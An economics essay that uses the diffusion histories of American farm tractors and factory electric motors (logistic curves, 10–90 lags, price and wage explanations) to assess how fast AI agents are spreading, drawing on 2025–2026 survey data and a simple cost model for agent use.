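# What the spread of tractors and electric motors says about the pace of AI agents

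## The tractor, the electric motor and how their spread is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its potential users after it goes on sale. It often takes decades. American farmers could buy a gasoline tractor in the 1900s, yet in 1950 fewer than half of American farms had one. American manufacturers first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, but motors did not supply half the driving power in their factories until about 1919. Both machines eventually became the normal way of doing the work, and census takers recorded nearly all of their spread by counting horses, tractors, steam engines and motors every few years.

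The two cases now interest people who forecast the spread of AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks of several steps by using tools (a web browser, a code editor, a company's database), with little human input between steps. Agents have been on sale for only a short time, so forecasters have to estimate how long adoption takes from technologies whose adoption is over. Tractors and motors took over work that farms and factories already did by other means, which is also what agents' makers promise for office work. The economic historian Paul David, a well-known advocate of the motor comparison, compared slow electrification with the slow gains from computers in a 1990 article on "the dynamo and the computer". The newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies David's comparison to AI. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the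 International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argues that AI, like steam, electricity and computing, will need new ways of organising work before it delivers its full benefits, though it will probably deliver them sooner. David was warier than many who cite him. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), he and Gavin Wright used the dynamo to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much, but denied that anyone could predict the computer's future path from the dynamo's curve.

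Kishtainy thinks AI is likely to be a general purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity, for example, helped nearly every industry, and engineers in those industries then invented things that depended on it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 formulation David and Wright quote, emphasized that advances in such a technology make its users' research more productive. Richard Lipsey and two co-authors later drew up formal criteria and a long list of technologies that met them, from the waterwheel to the internet. David and Wright objected that history may not have been long enough to contain so many revolutions.

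The electric motor counts as a general-purpose technology by anyone's criteria, but the tractor is a doubtful case. Lipsey's list includes the internal combustion engine, which powered the tractor, and manufacturers designed new harvesting machines to run off that engine, but the tractor was hardly used beyond the farm. For a forecast about AI agents, the motor is therefore the closer match in breadth of use, while the tractor is the better record of how millions of separate owners made the same purchase decision.

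### What each machine replaced

Horses and mules did the pulling on American farms in 1910. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that a mature farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year, and that between 1880 and 1920 draft animals on farms consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of all harvested cropland. The first gasoline tractors were huge machines modeled on the steam plow. They could plow, harrow and run belt-driven machinery, but they could not weed between rows of a growing crop. The Bull of 1913 was the first truly small and agile model, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced on an assembly line. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could work among growing row crops and power the implement behind it directly from its engine. The date of the first usable tractor therefore depends on the farm, since a wheat grower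 had no rows to weed and could do a good deal with a Fordson, while a corn grower had some reason to wait for the Farmall.

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. The number of tractors rose from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million by 1960.

A factory in the 1880s got its power from one large machine, a steam engine or a water wheel, which drove the other machines through shafts and belts. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* describes the arrangement, drawing on engineering journals of the time. Iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and these to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts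 and belts overhead turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown of the engine could stop the entire factory.

The motor first entered this system as a substitute for the steam engine. Early motors usually had less than one horsepower, and Frank Sprague, a former employee of Thomas Edison, built the first reliable larger ones in 1885. Printers, textile mills and clothing makers were early customers because they needed clean, steady power. Motors provided only 0.3 percent of the horsepower driving factory machinery in 1889. Steam engines still provided around 80 percent at the turn of the century, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the journal version of the same research. By 1929 motors provided about 78 percent.

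The table puts the two machines side by side. The tractor figures are Olmstead and Rhode's; the motor shares follow from Devine's horsepower counts.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower | Motors' share of factory horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | – | – | 4.8% |
| 1909 | – | – | 24.7% |
| 1919 (factories), 1920 (farms) | 3.6% | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 1929 (factories), 1930 (farms) | 13.5% | 40.0% | 78.4% |
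| 1939 (factories), 1940 (farms) | 23.1% | 64.8% | 86.1% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 87.7% | – |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (horsepower) | 72.3% | 96.6% | – |

### The S-shaped curve and the 10–90 lag

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the remaining non-users become few, so that a graph of it looks like a leaning S. The standard way to put numbers on the S goes back to Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of how American farmers took up a new, higher-yielding kind of seed. Griliches fitted one particular S, the logistic curve, to each state and crop district, and so reduced each place to an origin (when adoption got going), a slope (how fast it went) and a ceiling (where it stopped). Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, sets out the formula. With *s* for the share of users at time *t*, and *K* for the ceiling,

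*s* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *rt*))

The number *r* is the slope, and *a* fixes the curve's position in time. If everyone will adopt in the end, *K* is 1 and the formula rearranges into something easier to use:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *rt*

The fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) is the ratio of users to non-users. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of that ratio rises by the same amount, *r*, every year. The yearly gain in the share, *s*, is *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is small when there are few users or few non-users and largest when the two groups are equal. With *r* at 0.11, the share grows by about half a percentage point a year when it is 5 percent and by nearly three points a year when it is 50 percent.

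The 10–90 lag is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its possible users or uses. The ratio of users to non-users is 1 to 9 at 10 percent and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, so its logarithm rises from −ln 9 to ln 9, an increase of 4.39. The logarithm rises by *r* a year, so the lag is 4.39/*r* years.

Economists like this number because it lets them compare the spread of very different things. It is measured in years whatever the share describes, and it does not depend on the starting date. It also leaves out the two ends of the curve, where a logistic never quite reaches zero or its ceiling and the records tend to be worst.

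Leaving out the beginning can mislead readers, though. Factories took about twenty years, from 1883 to the early 1900s, to get 10 percent of their driving power from motors, and the motor's lag includes none of that time. Tractors did not reach 10 percent of farms until about 1927. Anyone who counts the thirty years from the first sale will expect the process to end about two decades before it does.

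The logistic curve describes adoption but does not explain it. Contagion, in which users pass the habit to non-users, can produce such a curve, and some technologies may spread that way. But Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* reproduces the tractor's S-curve without contagion, from changes in prices, wages and tractor quality.

### How long the two machines took

The share of farms with tractors rose from 3.6 percent in 1920 to 72.3 percent in 1959. The logarithm of the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without them rose from −3.29 to 0.96, an increase of 4.25 in 39 years, or 0.109 a year. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes an increase of 4.39, so at that rate the 10–90 lag is 40 years.

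The same calculation applied to horsepower gives a slope of 0.136 and a lag of 32 years. Larger farms bought tractors first, and each tractor added a lot of horsepower, so tractors accounted for 40 percent of the power on American farms when fewer than one farm in seven owned one. Total farm horsepower also rose more than 4.5-fold between 1910 and 1960, so the horsepower share reflects both the replacement of horses and growth in total power.

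Part of the gap arises because the 40-year figure assumes that every farm would eventually own a tractor, and many never needed to. In the censuses from 1940 to 1954, about a quarter of farms reported neither tractors nor draft animals, and Olmstead and Rhode think that many of these hired a contractor. Ownership was still only 80.8 percent in 1969. Using that as the ceiling reduces the lag measured by farms to about 33 years, almost the same as the lag measured by horsepower.

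Counting only the farms that had fully replaced horses and mules with tractors gives a third answer. In 1940 only 4.5 percent of farms had a tractor and no horses or mules, and four-fifths of tractor owners still kept animals. By 1954 the tractor-only share was 37.6 percent, which implies a lag of 24 years on a curve that starts much later. The choice of measure alone can therefore change the answer by a decade or more, though none of these measures is wrong. Anyone measuring the spread of AI agents must likewise choose between counting the firms that use an agent for anything and measuring the share of work that agents do.

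For motors, the 1899 and 1929 shares give a slope of 0.142 and a lag of 31 years. The often-quoted round figures of "under 5" and "nearly 80" percent give 30 years. If the starting share is rounded up to 10 percent in 1900, the lag becomes 36 or 37 years. Keeping the 1899 figure and moving the end point to 1939 has the same effect. The upper end of the range is safer, because motors had passed 10 percent in the first years of the century and had still not reached 90 percent in 1939.

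This also shows that neither machine kept to its curve, and that a decade of good census data from the middle of the process was not enough to forecast either one. A forecaster in 1910 could reasonably have extended the trend from 1899 to 1909 and predicted that motors would reach 90 percent of factory power by about 1927, which was too early. For tractors, a forecast from the 1930s would have been too low. Their slope by farms during that decade, which included the Depression, was less than half what it had been in the 1920s. Extending it would have put tractors on 51 percent of farms in 1959, when the real share was 72 percent.

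National figures hide large regional differences in when farms adopted tractors. Tractors reached 10 percent of farms in the states from Minnesota to Kansas by about 1922, but in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi only in about 1946. Adoption then went somewhat faster in the southern states, with a lag of about 33 years, compared with 39 in the earlier group. A single national curve averages over states that started almost 25 years apart, so it is flatter than it would be if they had all started together.

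### How other innovations compare

*Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996) has the broadest collection of lags, covering 265 cases of technical, economic and social change in the United States. The most common lag is between 15 and 30 years. Manuelli and Seshadri give this as the lag for "most" diffusion processes, which is a little stronger than Grübler's wording. The average is 41 years because a minority of cases took a century or more. The sample includes changes such as the spread of literacy, and Grübler acknowledges that it under-represents quick phenomena like clothing fashions. Manuelli and Seshadri also cite a smaller group of 21 innovations with a lag of 15 years.

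| Innovation (United States) | 10–90 lag in years | Source of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, by region | 4–12 | Manuelli and Seshadri, from Griliches's estimates |
| Cars in place of horses, off the farm | 12 | Grübler |
| Diesel locomotives | about 10, or 25 | Stokey; Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Canals | 31 | Grübler |
| Electric motors in factories | 30–37 | calculated above |
| Tractors on farms | 32–40 | calculated above |
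| Steam locomotives | 54 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Railway network | 55 | Grübler |
| Surfaced roads | 64 | Grübler |

Tractors and electric motors took longer to spread than the most common range of times, but about as long as the average. Hybrid corn was among the fastest to spread, and farmers who adopted it had to buy different seed but no new equipment. The networks among the slowest had to be built mile by mile.

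The second row is useful because the car and the tractor displaced the same animal, in the same country, with the same kind of engine. Away from farms, by Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, the number of working animals was still rising until 1923. The horse and the fuel don't explain this difference in speed. The car could do nearly all of a carriage horse's work from early on, while a tractor of 1920 could do only some of a farm horse's.

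The table gives two lags for the diesel locomotive because the sources disagree. Stokey reports that diesels went from about 10 percent of American locomotives in 1945 to almost 90 percent in 1955, whereas Manuelli and Seshadri cite an estimate of 25 years. Railways counted their locomotives carefully, so a discrepancy this large is reason to doubt the precision of the other figures in the table.

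The evidence on whether technologies now spread faster than they used to is mixed. Stokey summarises work by Diego Comin and colleagues, who find that more recent inventions take less time to first reach a country. Grübler studied how long a technology takes to spread once it has arrived, and found that individual technologies spread no faster than in the past, other things being equal, but that more of them are spreading at once. Late starters tend to catch up quickly. British industry electrified well after American industry but, David and Wright note, had essentially drawn level by the end of the 1930s.

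All these lags come from technologies that spread. Grübler mentions the thousand or more patents that nineteenth-century American inventors took out on devices to stop sparks flying from wood-burning locomotives. None of them solved the problem, which went away when railways gave up steam, and tables of 10–90 lags don't include spark arresters. Applying the 15 to 30 years from Grübler's sample to AI agents therefore assumes that agents will spread too.

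## How far AI agents have spread by late 2026

About a quarter of American firms with employees use some form of AI, and about one American worker in eight uses it every day. Nobody has reliable figures for how many firms run agents or how much of the country's work agents do. These four measures can differ widely. With tractors, for example, the share of farm horsepower they supplied was much higher than the share of farms that had them. The opposite seems to be true of AI, since many firms use it but most of them use it for rather little.

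### Firms that use any AI

The largest regular count is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel at a time, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks. The sample covers only businesses with employees and, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), leaves out railroads, the Postal Service and farms.

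The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. A bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the share that did as 17 to 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has kept rising since, to 21.7 percent in late June, 24.6 percent in early October and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's running table of the Census results.

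Small changes in the question's wording can change this number a lot. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the rate under that wording rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. A month later, under a broader question, it was 17 percent. The Bureau changed the form again on October 19, 2026, because an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The rate barely changed, probably because the new question also gives the old name.

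Estimates of AI use depend as much on how firms are weighted as on how the question is worded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau added to its survey in the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10 percent, so the results depend on AI users having been about as willing to reply as other firms. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in a business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises this to 32 percent, because larger firms use AI more and firms with 250 or more employees have over half of all jobs.

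Other surveys give far higher rates. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of about 1,000 executives, firms that used AI accounted for 78 percent of employment. Allen thinks the gaps come mostly from who is sampled and whether the survey counts firms or people.

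Weighting explains only part of the gap between the two business surveys. Even when both are weighted by employment, the Census supplement gives 32 percent and the executives' survey gives 78 percent for the same winter. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the question. The Atlanta Fed offers executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and counts a firm as a user if it uses any one of them. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may still be thinking of substantial use when they answer, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use.

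Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In Britain, 71 percent of the firms surveyed used AI. Half a year later, in June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees did, and only a tenth of the firms using AI said they used it extensively. The same twofold gap between executive surveys and official statistics thus appears in a second country.

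Counting payments avoids relying on what people say. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, using data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, because they chose to use Ramp. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's comparison of the main estimates, raises a similar concern about a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use. More than a third of the respondents work for organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue.

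| Source and date | Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, October–November 2026 | US firms with employees | AI in any function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Census supplement, winter 2025–26 | the same, weighted by employment | AI in a business function | 32% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more employees | at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US firms in Ramp's payment data | a payment for AI during the month | 56% |
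| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | any of seven technologies | 78% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | respondents in 97 countries | regular use in one function or more | nearly 90% |

The Census rate is the best of these to compare with the share of farms that had a tractor. It comes from a sample of nearly all kinds of business, and each firm counts equally in it, as each farm did in the farm census.

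### Workers who use it

Surveys give similar figures for how many workers use AI daily but different figures for how many use it at all. In the survey of individuals that Allen cites, 41 percent used generative AI at work in November 2025 and 12 percent used it every day. Gallup found that 50 percent used AI at least a few times a year and 13 percent used it daily in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers in a March household survey had used AI for at least one of eleven listed tasks. Of these, 24 percent had used it every day in the previous week, which is 13 percent of all workers, and 30 percent had not used it that week.

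The broad adoption rate depends on how little use is enough to count. A farmer who bought a tractor had paid for a machine that would do field work for years, whereas a clerk can ask a chatbot to reword a letter once without committing themselves or their employer to anything. Some surveys try to exclude such light use. *Liberty Street Economics* (2026) does not count firms that use AI only to look things up, and still reports that 51 percent of manufacturers in the New York Fed's region use it. Far fewer firms use AI routinely. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said that their firm used AI, but only 43 of them said that many employees used it regularly.

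### Firms that run agents

No official survey measures how far AI agents have spread. The questionnaire for the winter supplement to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) mentions "virtual agents" as an example of AI but has no separate question about agents. The ONS list of technologies has no category for them either, so a firm whose agents process invoices overnight ticks the same box as a firm whose manager drafts emails with a chatbot. In *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026) report for the OECD that some small firms are experimenting with agents, but their sample is not representative.

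*How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Software development and IT account for 67 percent of the tools, and 90 percent of the downloaded servers (the programs that offer the tools) mainly hosted tools of that kind. Finance and business management account for 18 percent of the tools but only 5 percent of downloads. Agents had therefore spread much further among programmers than among other office workers.

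*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring work. It collects "skill files", the written instructions that configure an agent for a particular job, from public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then estimates what share of each occupation's tasks somebody has already built an agent for. The index can rank occupations, but it misses whatever companies build privately, and it counts unused skill files the same as ones that run every hour.

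### The share of work that agents do

Horsepower worked as a common measure because horses, steam engines and motors can all be rated in it, though it measured capacity, so an idle tractor still counted. Office work has no such unit. The nearest equivalent would be the hours people would have needed to do the work agents now do, as a share of all working hours, but nobody has that figure.

AI companies' own records cannot show what share of a firm's work AI does. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface was automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task, compared with about half of use in the Claude chatbot. These are shares of Claude's use, so a firm could automate every request it sends to Claude and still have people do 99 percent of its work.

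The Census supplement at least gives an upper limit on how many firms have handed tasks to agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help employees with their tasks. At most 34 percent of AI-using firms, or about 6 percent of all firms, had therefore let AI take over any task from an employee. Of the firms that did so, 71 percent handed over only a small number of tasks, so AI, including agents, had taken over more than a few tasks at fewer than 2 percent of all firms. The limit applies to last winter and counts firms equally, so weighting by employment would raise it.

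The household survey of March 2026 also supports a rough estimate of hours saved. Workers who had used AI in the previous week said how much longer their work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four, and 15 percent more than four. If those who said more than four hours saved six on average, the mean is about two hours per user. About 39 percent of workers had used AI that week, so the saving averages about 0.8 hours across all workers, or 2 percent of a 40-hour week. If the top group saved ten hours on average, the figure is 2.5 percent.

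This figure covers all AI, and people are poor judges of time saved. It also misses agents that run on company servers without a worker involved. Still, it is the closest public measure to a horsepower share. Electric motors passed 2 percent of factory horsepower sometime in the 1890s.

### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang compare electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI by counting years from each one's "first usable product". They start electricity's count at the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo and AI's at GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI released in 2019. The last column below counts from other defensible dates for some of the technologies.

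| Technology | Clock starts | Share reached | Years taken | Years from another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | 10% of factory power | 8 | about 21, from the first factory use in 1883 |
| Computers at work | 1977 | 25% of workers | 7 | 3, from the IBM PC of 1981 |
| Internet at work | 1995 | 42% of workers | 6 | – |
| Generative AI at work | February 2019 | 45% of workers | 7 | 3½, from ChatGPT in November 2022 |
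| AI in firms | February 2019 | 24% of firms | nearly 8 | 4, from ChatGPT |

Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's diffusion at work "has been fast but not without precedent", since the internet had spread about as far at about the same age. Their conclusion depends on counting AI's age from GPT-2. Few people could have done office work with GPT-2, whereas the computers of 1977 were finished products on sale to the public. Counting from ChatGPT seems fairer, and on that basis AI has spread much faster than the internet. Appel and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that AI took two years to reach a level that the internet took about five years to reach, and they call the speed unprecedented. Both starting dates are too early for agents, because neither GPT-2 nor the first ChatGPT could use tools to carry out a task of several steps.

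The rows also measure different things. The motor figure is a share of the power in use, while every other row counts people or firms that use the technology at all. On the 2 percent estimate, AI seven years after GPT-2 was well behind motors eight years after Niagara. If motors are counted from 1883 instead, AI is well ahead, because motors had reached only 0.3 percent after six years.

The slope of the curve is a better test because it needs no starting date. For firms, the slope was 0.51 a year from September 2023 to October 2025, under the old Census wording, and about 0.5 in the year after the wording changed. Either rate implies that going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about nine years, compared with 31 for motors and 40 for tractors by the same method. For workers, the survey of individuals implies ten to fifteen years, depending on the quarters compared.

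These lags describe light use, and they rest on the assumption that every firm and every worker will eventually use AI. Computer use at work shows that such an assumption can be wrong. The slope of its adoption curve was 0.11 a year from 1984 to 1989, about the same as the tractor's, but fell to 0.04 between 1993 and 2003. In 2003, 44 percent of employed Americans still did not use a computer at work.

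## Prices, wages and an improving machine

American farmers took about 40 years to adopt the tractor, and most economic historians who have studied the question think that was too long. Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one. Prices seem to support this view. The real price of a mid-sized tractor fell steeply between 1910 and 1920, and in the 1940s and 1950s it was about the same as in the 1920s. If price had been all that mattered, farmers should have bought tractors as quickly in the 1920s as they did in the 1940s.

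Manuelli and Seshadri think that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also improved, and one bought in 1950 was far better than one sold for a similar price in the 1920s. Keeping horses in a given year was a mistake only if a tractor available then would have done the same work more cheaply at that year's wages.

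### A model without frictions

Economists use "frictions" to mean whatever keeps people from adopting a profitable technology, such as ignorance, habit or lack of credit. Manuelli and Seshadri's model has no frictions. A single farmer represents the whole country. Each year the farmer rents tractors, horses and land and hires workers in the mix that gives the highest profit at current prices. The farmer can rent a tractor for any length of time, so nobody in the model has to save up for one or has a farm too small to use one. This is a strong assumption, because credit and farm size did matter to real farmers.

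Production has three layers. Tractors and their drivers produce tractor power, and horses and the people who work with them produce horse power. The farmer combines the two kinds of power, then uses the total with land and other labour to grow crops.

How a farmer responds to a price change depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at 5.46 between tractor power and horse power, 1.7 between tractors and labour, and 1.1 between horses and labour. With an elasticity of 5.46, a 10 percent rise in the relative cost of horse power leads the farmer to use 68 percent more tractor power per unit of horse power, compared with 10 percent more if the elasticity were 1.

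The two smaller numbers are the reason wages matter so much. When wages rise, a farmer with tractors has more scope than a farmer with horses to save labour by using more machinery per worker. Horses also needed care when they were not working. The Department of Agriculture estimated that, compared with 1917–21, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care in 1944. Higher wages therefore raised the cost of horse power more than the cost of tractor power, and because the two were such close substitutes, farmers shifted a lot of work to tractors in response to a modest difference in cost.

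To measure quality, Manuelli and Seshadri compared the prices and features of nearly every tractor model sold between 1920 and 1955. Ten percent more horsepower, for example, added about 6 percent to a tractor's price, and rubber tires added about 18 percent. They used these values to build an index of the average tractor's quality. The index more than doubled over the period, while the average tractor's real price rose only modestly.

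They then put the actual prices, wages and interest rates for 1910 to 1960 into the model, and its predictions followed the real number of tractors closely, including the slow start and the acceleration after 1940. Part of this match is by design, because they chose the model's parameters to fit the number of tractors and horses relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) every year to match output. The path between those two years is still a real test, and so are farm employment and land prices, which they did not fit. The model's predictions have a correlation of 0.73 with actual farm employment and 0.67 with actual land prices. It does worse on horses, whose numbers fall much faster after 1940 in the model than in reality.

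Manuelli and Seshadri also ran the model with one feature changed at a time:

| Change to the model | Predicted number of tractors |
|---|---|
| Wages stay at their 1910 level | about 30% too low in the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality stays at its 1910 level | far too low in every decade, especially after 1940 |
| All three elasticities equal 1 | far too low |
| Horse prices stay at their 1910 level | hardly changes |

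Improving quality thus seems to have mattered even more than rising wages. A separate analysis of state data by Olmstead and Rhode is consistent with this. They find that the fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explains about 22 percent of the rise in adoption between 1920 and 1960. Most of the rest consists of differences between years that their variables do not explain, which they attribute partly to better tractors. These differences could also reflect the spread of information, which Manuelli and Seshadri leave out.

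The conclusion that adoption was not slow also takes the tractor's improvement as given. Manuelli and Seshadri say that they ignore any frictions that slowed this improvement. Even if farmers were right to wait for a better tractor, that doesn't explain why one took until the 1930s and 1940s to arrive.

### Why a buyer gains by waiting

Someone who buys a fast-improving machine loses money when a better or cheaper one comes out. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson tractor from $625 to $395. A farmer who had bought one the month before could have saved $230 by waiting a few weeks.

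Manuelli and Seshadri include this loss in the yearly cost of a tractor. Leaving out running costs, their formula comes to

yearly cost = price × [1 − (1 − *δ*) / ((1 + *r*)(1 + *g*))]

where *δ* is the share of its value that a tractor loses to wear each year, *r* is the interest rate, and *g* is the yearly rate at which manufacturers get better at making tractors, so that the same quality costs less. Take a $1,000 tractor with 10 percent wear and 5 percent interest. If tractors are not getting cheaper to make, it costs $143 a year. If *g* is 5 percent, it costs $184, because next year's buyers will pay less for the same machine and the old one loses value accordingly. The full formula adds a further charge when quality improves, since an old tractor then costs more to run for each unit of work than a new one.

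Between 1920 and 1955 manufacturers' productivity rose by about 50 percent, or 1.2 percent a year. Growth at that rate raises the yearly cost in the example by only 7 percent. Farmers had much more reason to wait in the 1910s, when prices were falling fast, and a farmer who put off buying in 1915 was probably sensible to do so.

### What happened to the horses

Olmstead and Rhode also reject the idea that farmers were slow, but their explanation starts with horses. A farm in 1920 already had horses that would work for years. When tractors took over some of that work, horses became cheaper. The real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed, the main expense of keeping horses, became cheaper too, because tractors increased the supply of crops. Many historians have found that horses and tractors cost about the same to use in the 1920s and 1930s, and have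 wondered why the new machine had so small an advantage. Olmstead and Rhode answer that the price of horses fell until using them was competitive again.

This could not last, because breeders would only raise new horses if a grown horse sold for more than it cost to raise. Olmstead and Rhode calculated the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising it, starting from a 1912 government survey of what it cost to raise a colt to the age of three. The ratio is similar to Tobin's q, which economists use to compare the market price of an asset with the cost of making a new one. Breeding followed the ratio closely from 1914 to 1960. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the total stock of animals by 7 to 9 percent within about three years.

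Breeders reacted long before most farmers had a tractor. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915 and by the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that farmers were raising only about half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

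From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Measuring by horsepower favors the tractor a little, since one tractor has the power of many horses, but breeding records, which don't depend on horsepower, show the same shift. In 1925 only 7.4 percent of farms had a tractor. Most people investing in new farm power had therefore chosen tractors decades before most farms owned one, and much of the remaining delay was the time existing horses took to grow old. Likewise, what firms newly buy, or hire new people to do, should show a switch to AI agents sooner than a count of what they already have.

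The two papers disagree about whether cheap horses slowed the spread of tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the price of a horse was a small part of the cost of using one, so keeping it at its 1910 level hardly changes their results. Olmstead and Rhode think falling horse and feed prices delayed adoption, particularly in the South. Only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had tractors in 1925, but the price of horses there had halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere needed fewer horses. Caterpillar's dealers in California accepted horses in part payment for tractors, then shipped the horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

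Both accounts could be right. Manuelli and Seshadri describe a test that holds the price of horses constant but not the price of feed, and their model treats the country as one farm, so it cannot show a delay in one region. Olmstead and Rhode do not estimate how many years cheap horses delayed the tractor. The price of the animals alone probably made little difference nationally. Cheap feed may have made more, and the argument for a delay is strongest in the South.

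### When an agent pays

A firm that is thinking about using an AI agent has to make the farmer's comparison one task at a time. Suppose a person can do the task in *h* hours at an hourly wage of *w*, so that the old method costs *w* × *h*. With an agent, the firm pays *a* for the run, plus *w* × *v* for the *v* hours that someone spends reviewing the output. The output is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the person has to do the task after all, which costs another *w* × *h*. The agent is cheaper on average if

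*a* + *wv* + (1 − *p*)*wh* < *wh*

which simplifies to

*a* + *wv* < *pwh*

The left side is what the firm spends on trying the agent, and the right side is the labour it can expect to save. The table gives an example for a two-hour task at a wage of $50.

| | Run (*a*) | Review (*v*) | Chance usable (*p*) | Cost of trying | Labour saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | $5 | 0.5 hours | 0.7 | $30 | $70 | $40 |
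| Task B | $5 | 1 hour | 0.5 | $55 | $50 | −$5 |
| Task B, free agent | $0 | 1 hour | 0.5 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Task B, more reliable agent | $5 | 1 hour | 0.6 | $55 | $60 | $5 |
| Task B, quicker review | $5 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 | $30 | $50 | $20 |
| Task A, dearer agent | $30 | 0.5 hours | 0.7 | $55 | $70 | $15 |

The agent saves the firm money on task A but loses money on task B, though the run costs $5 in both. On task B, a free agent would only break even, while halving the review time would save $20. On task A, the firm could pay six times as much for the run and still save money.

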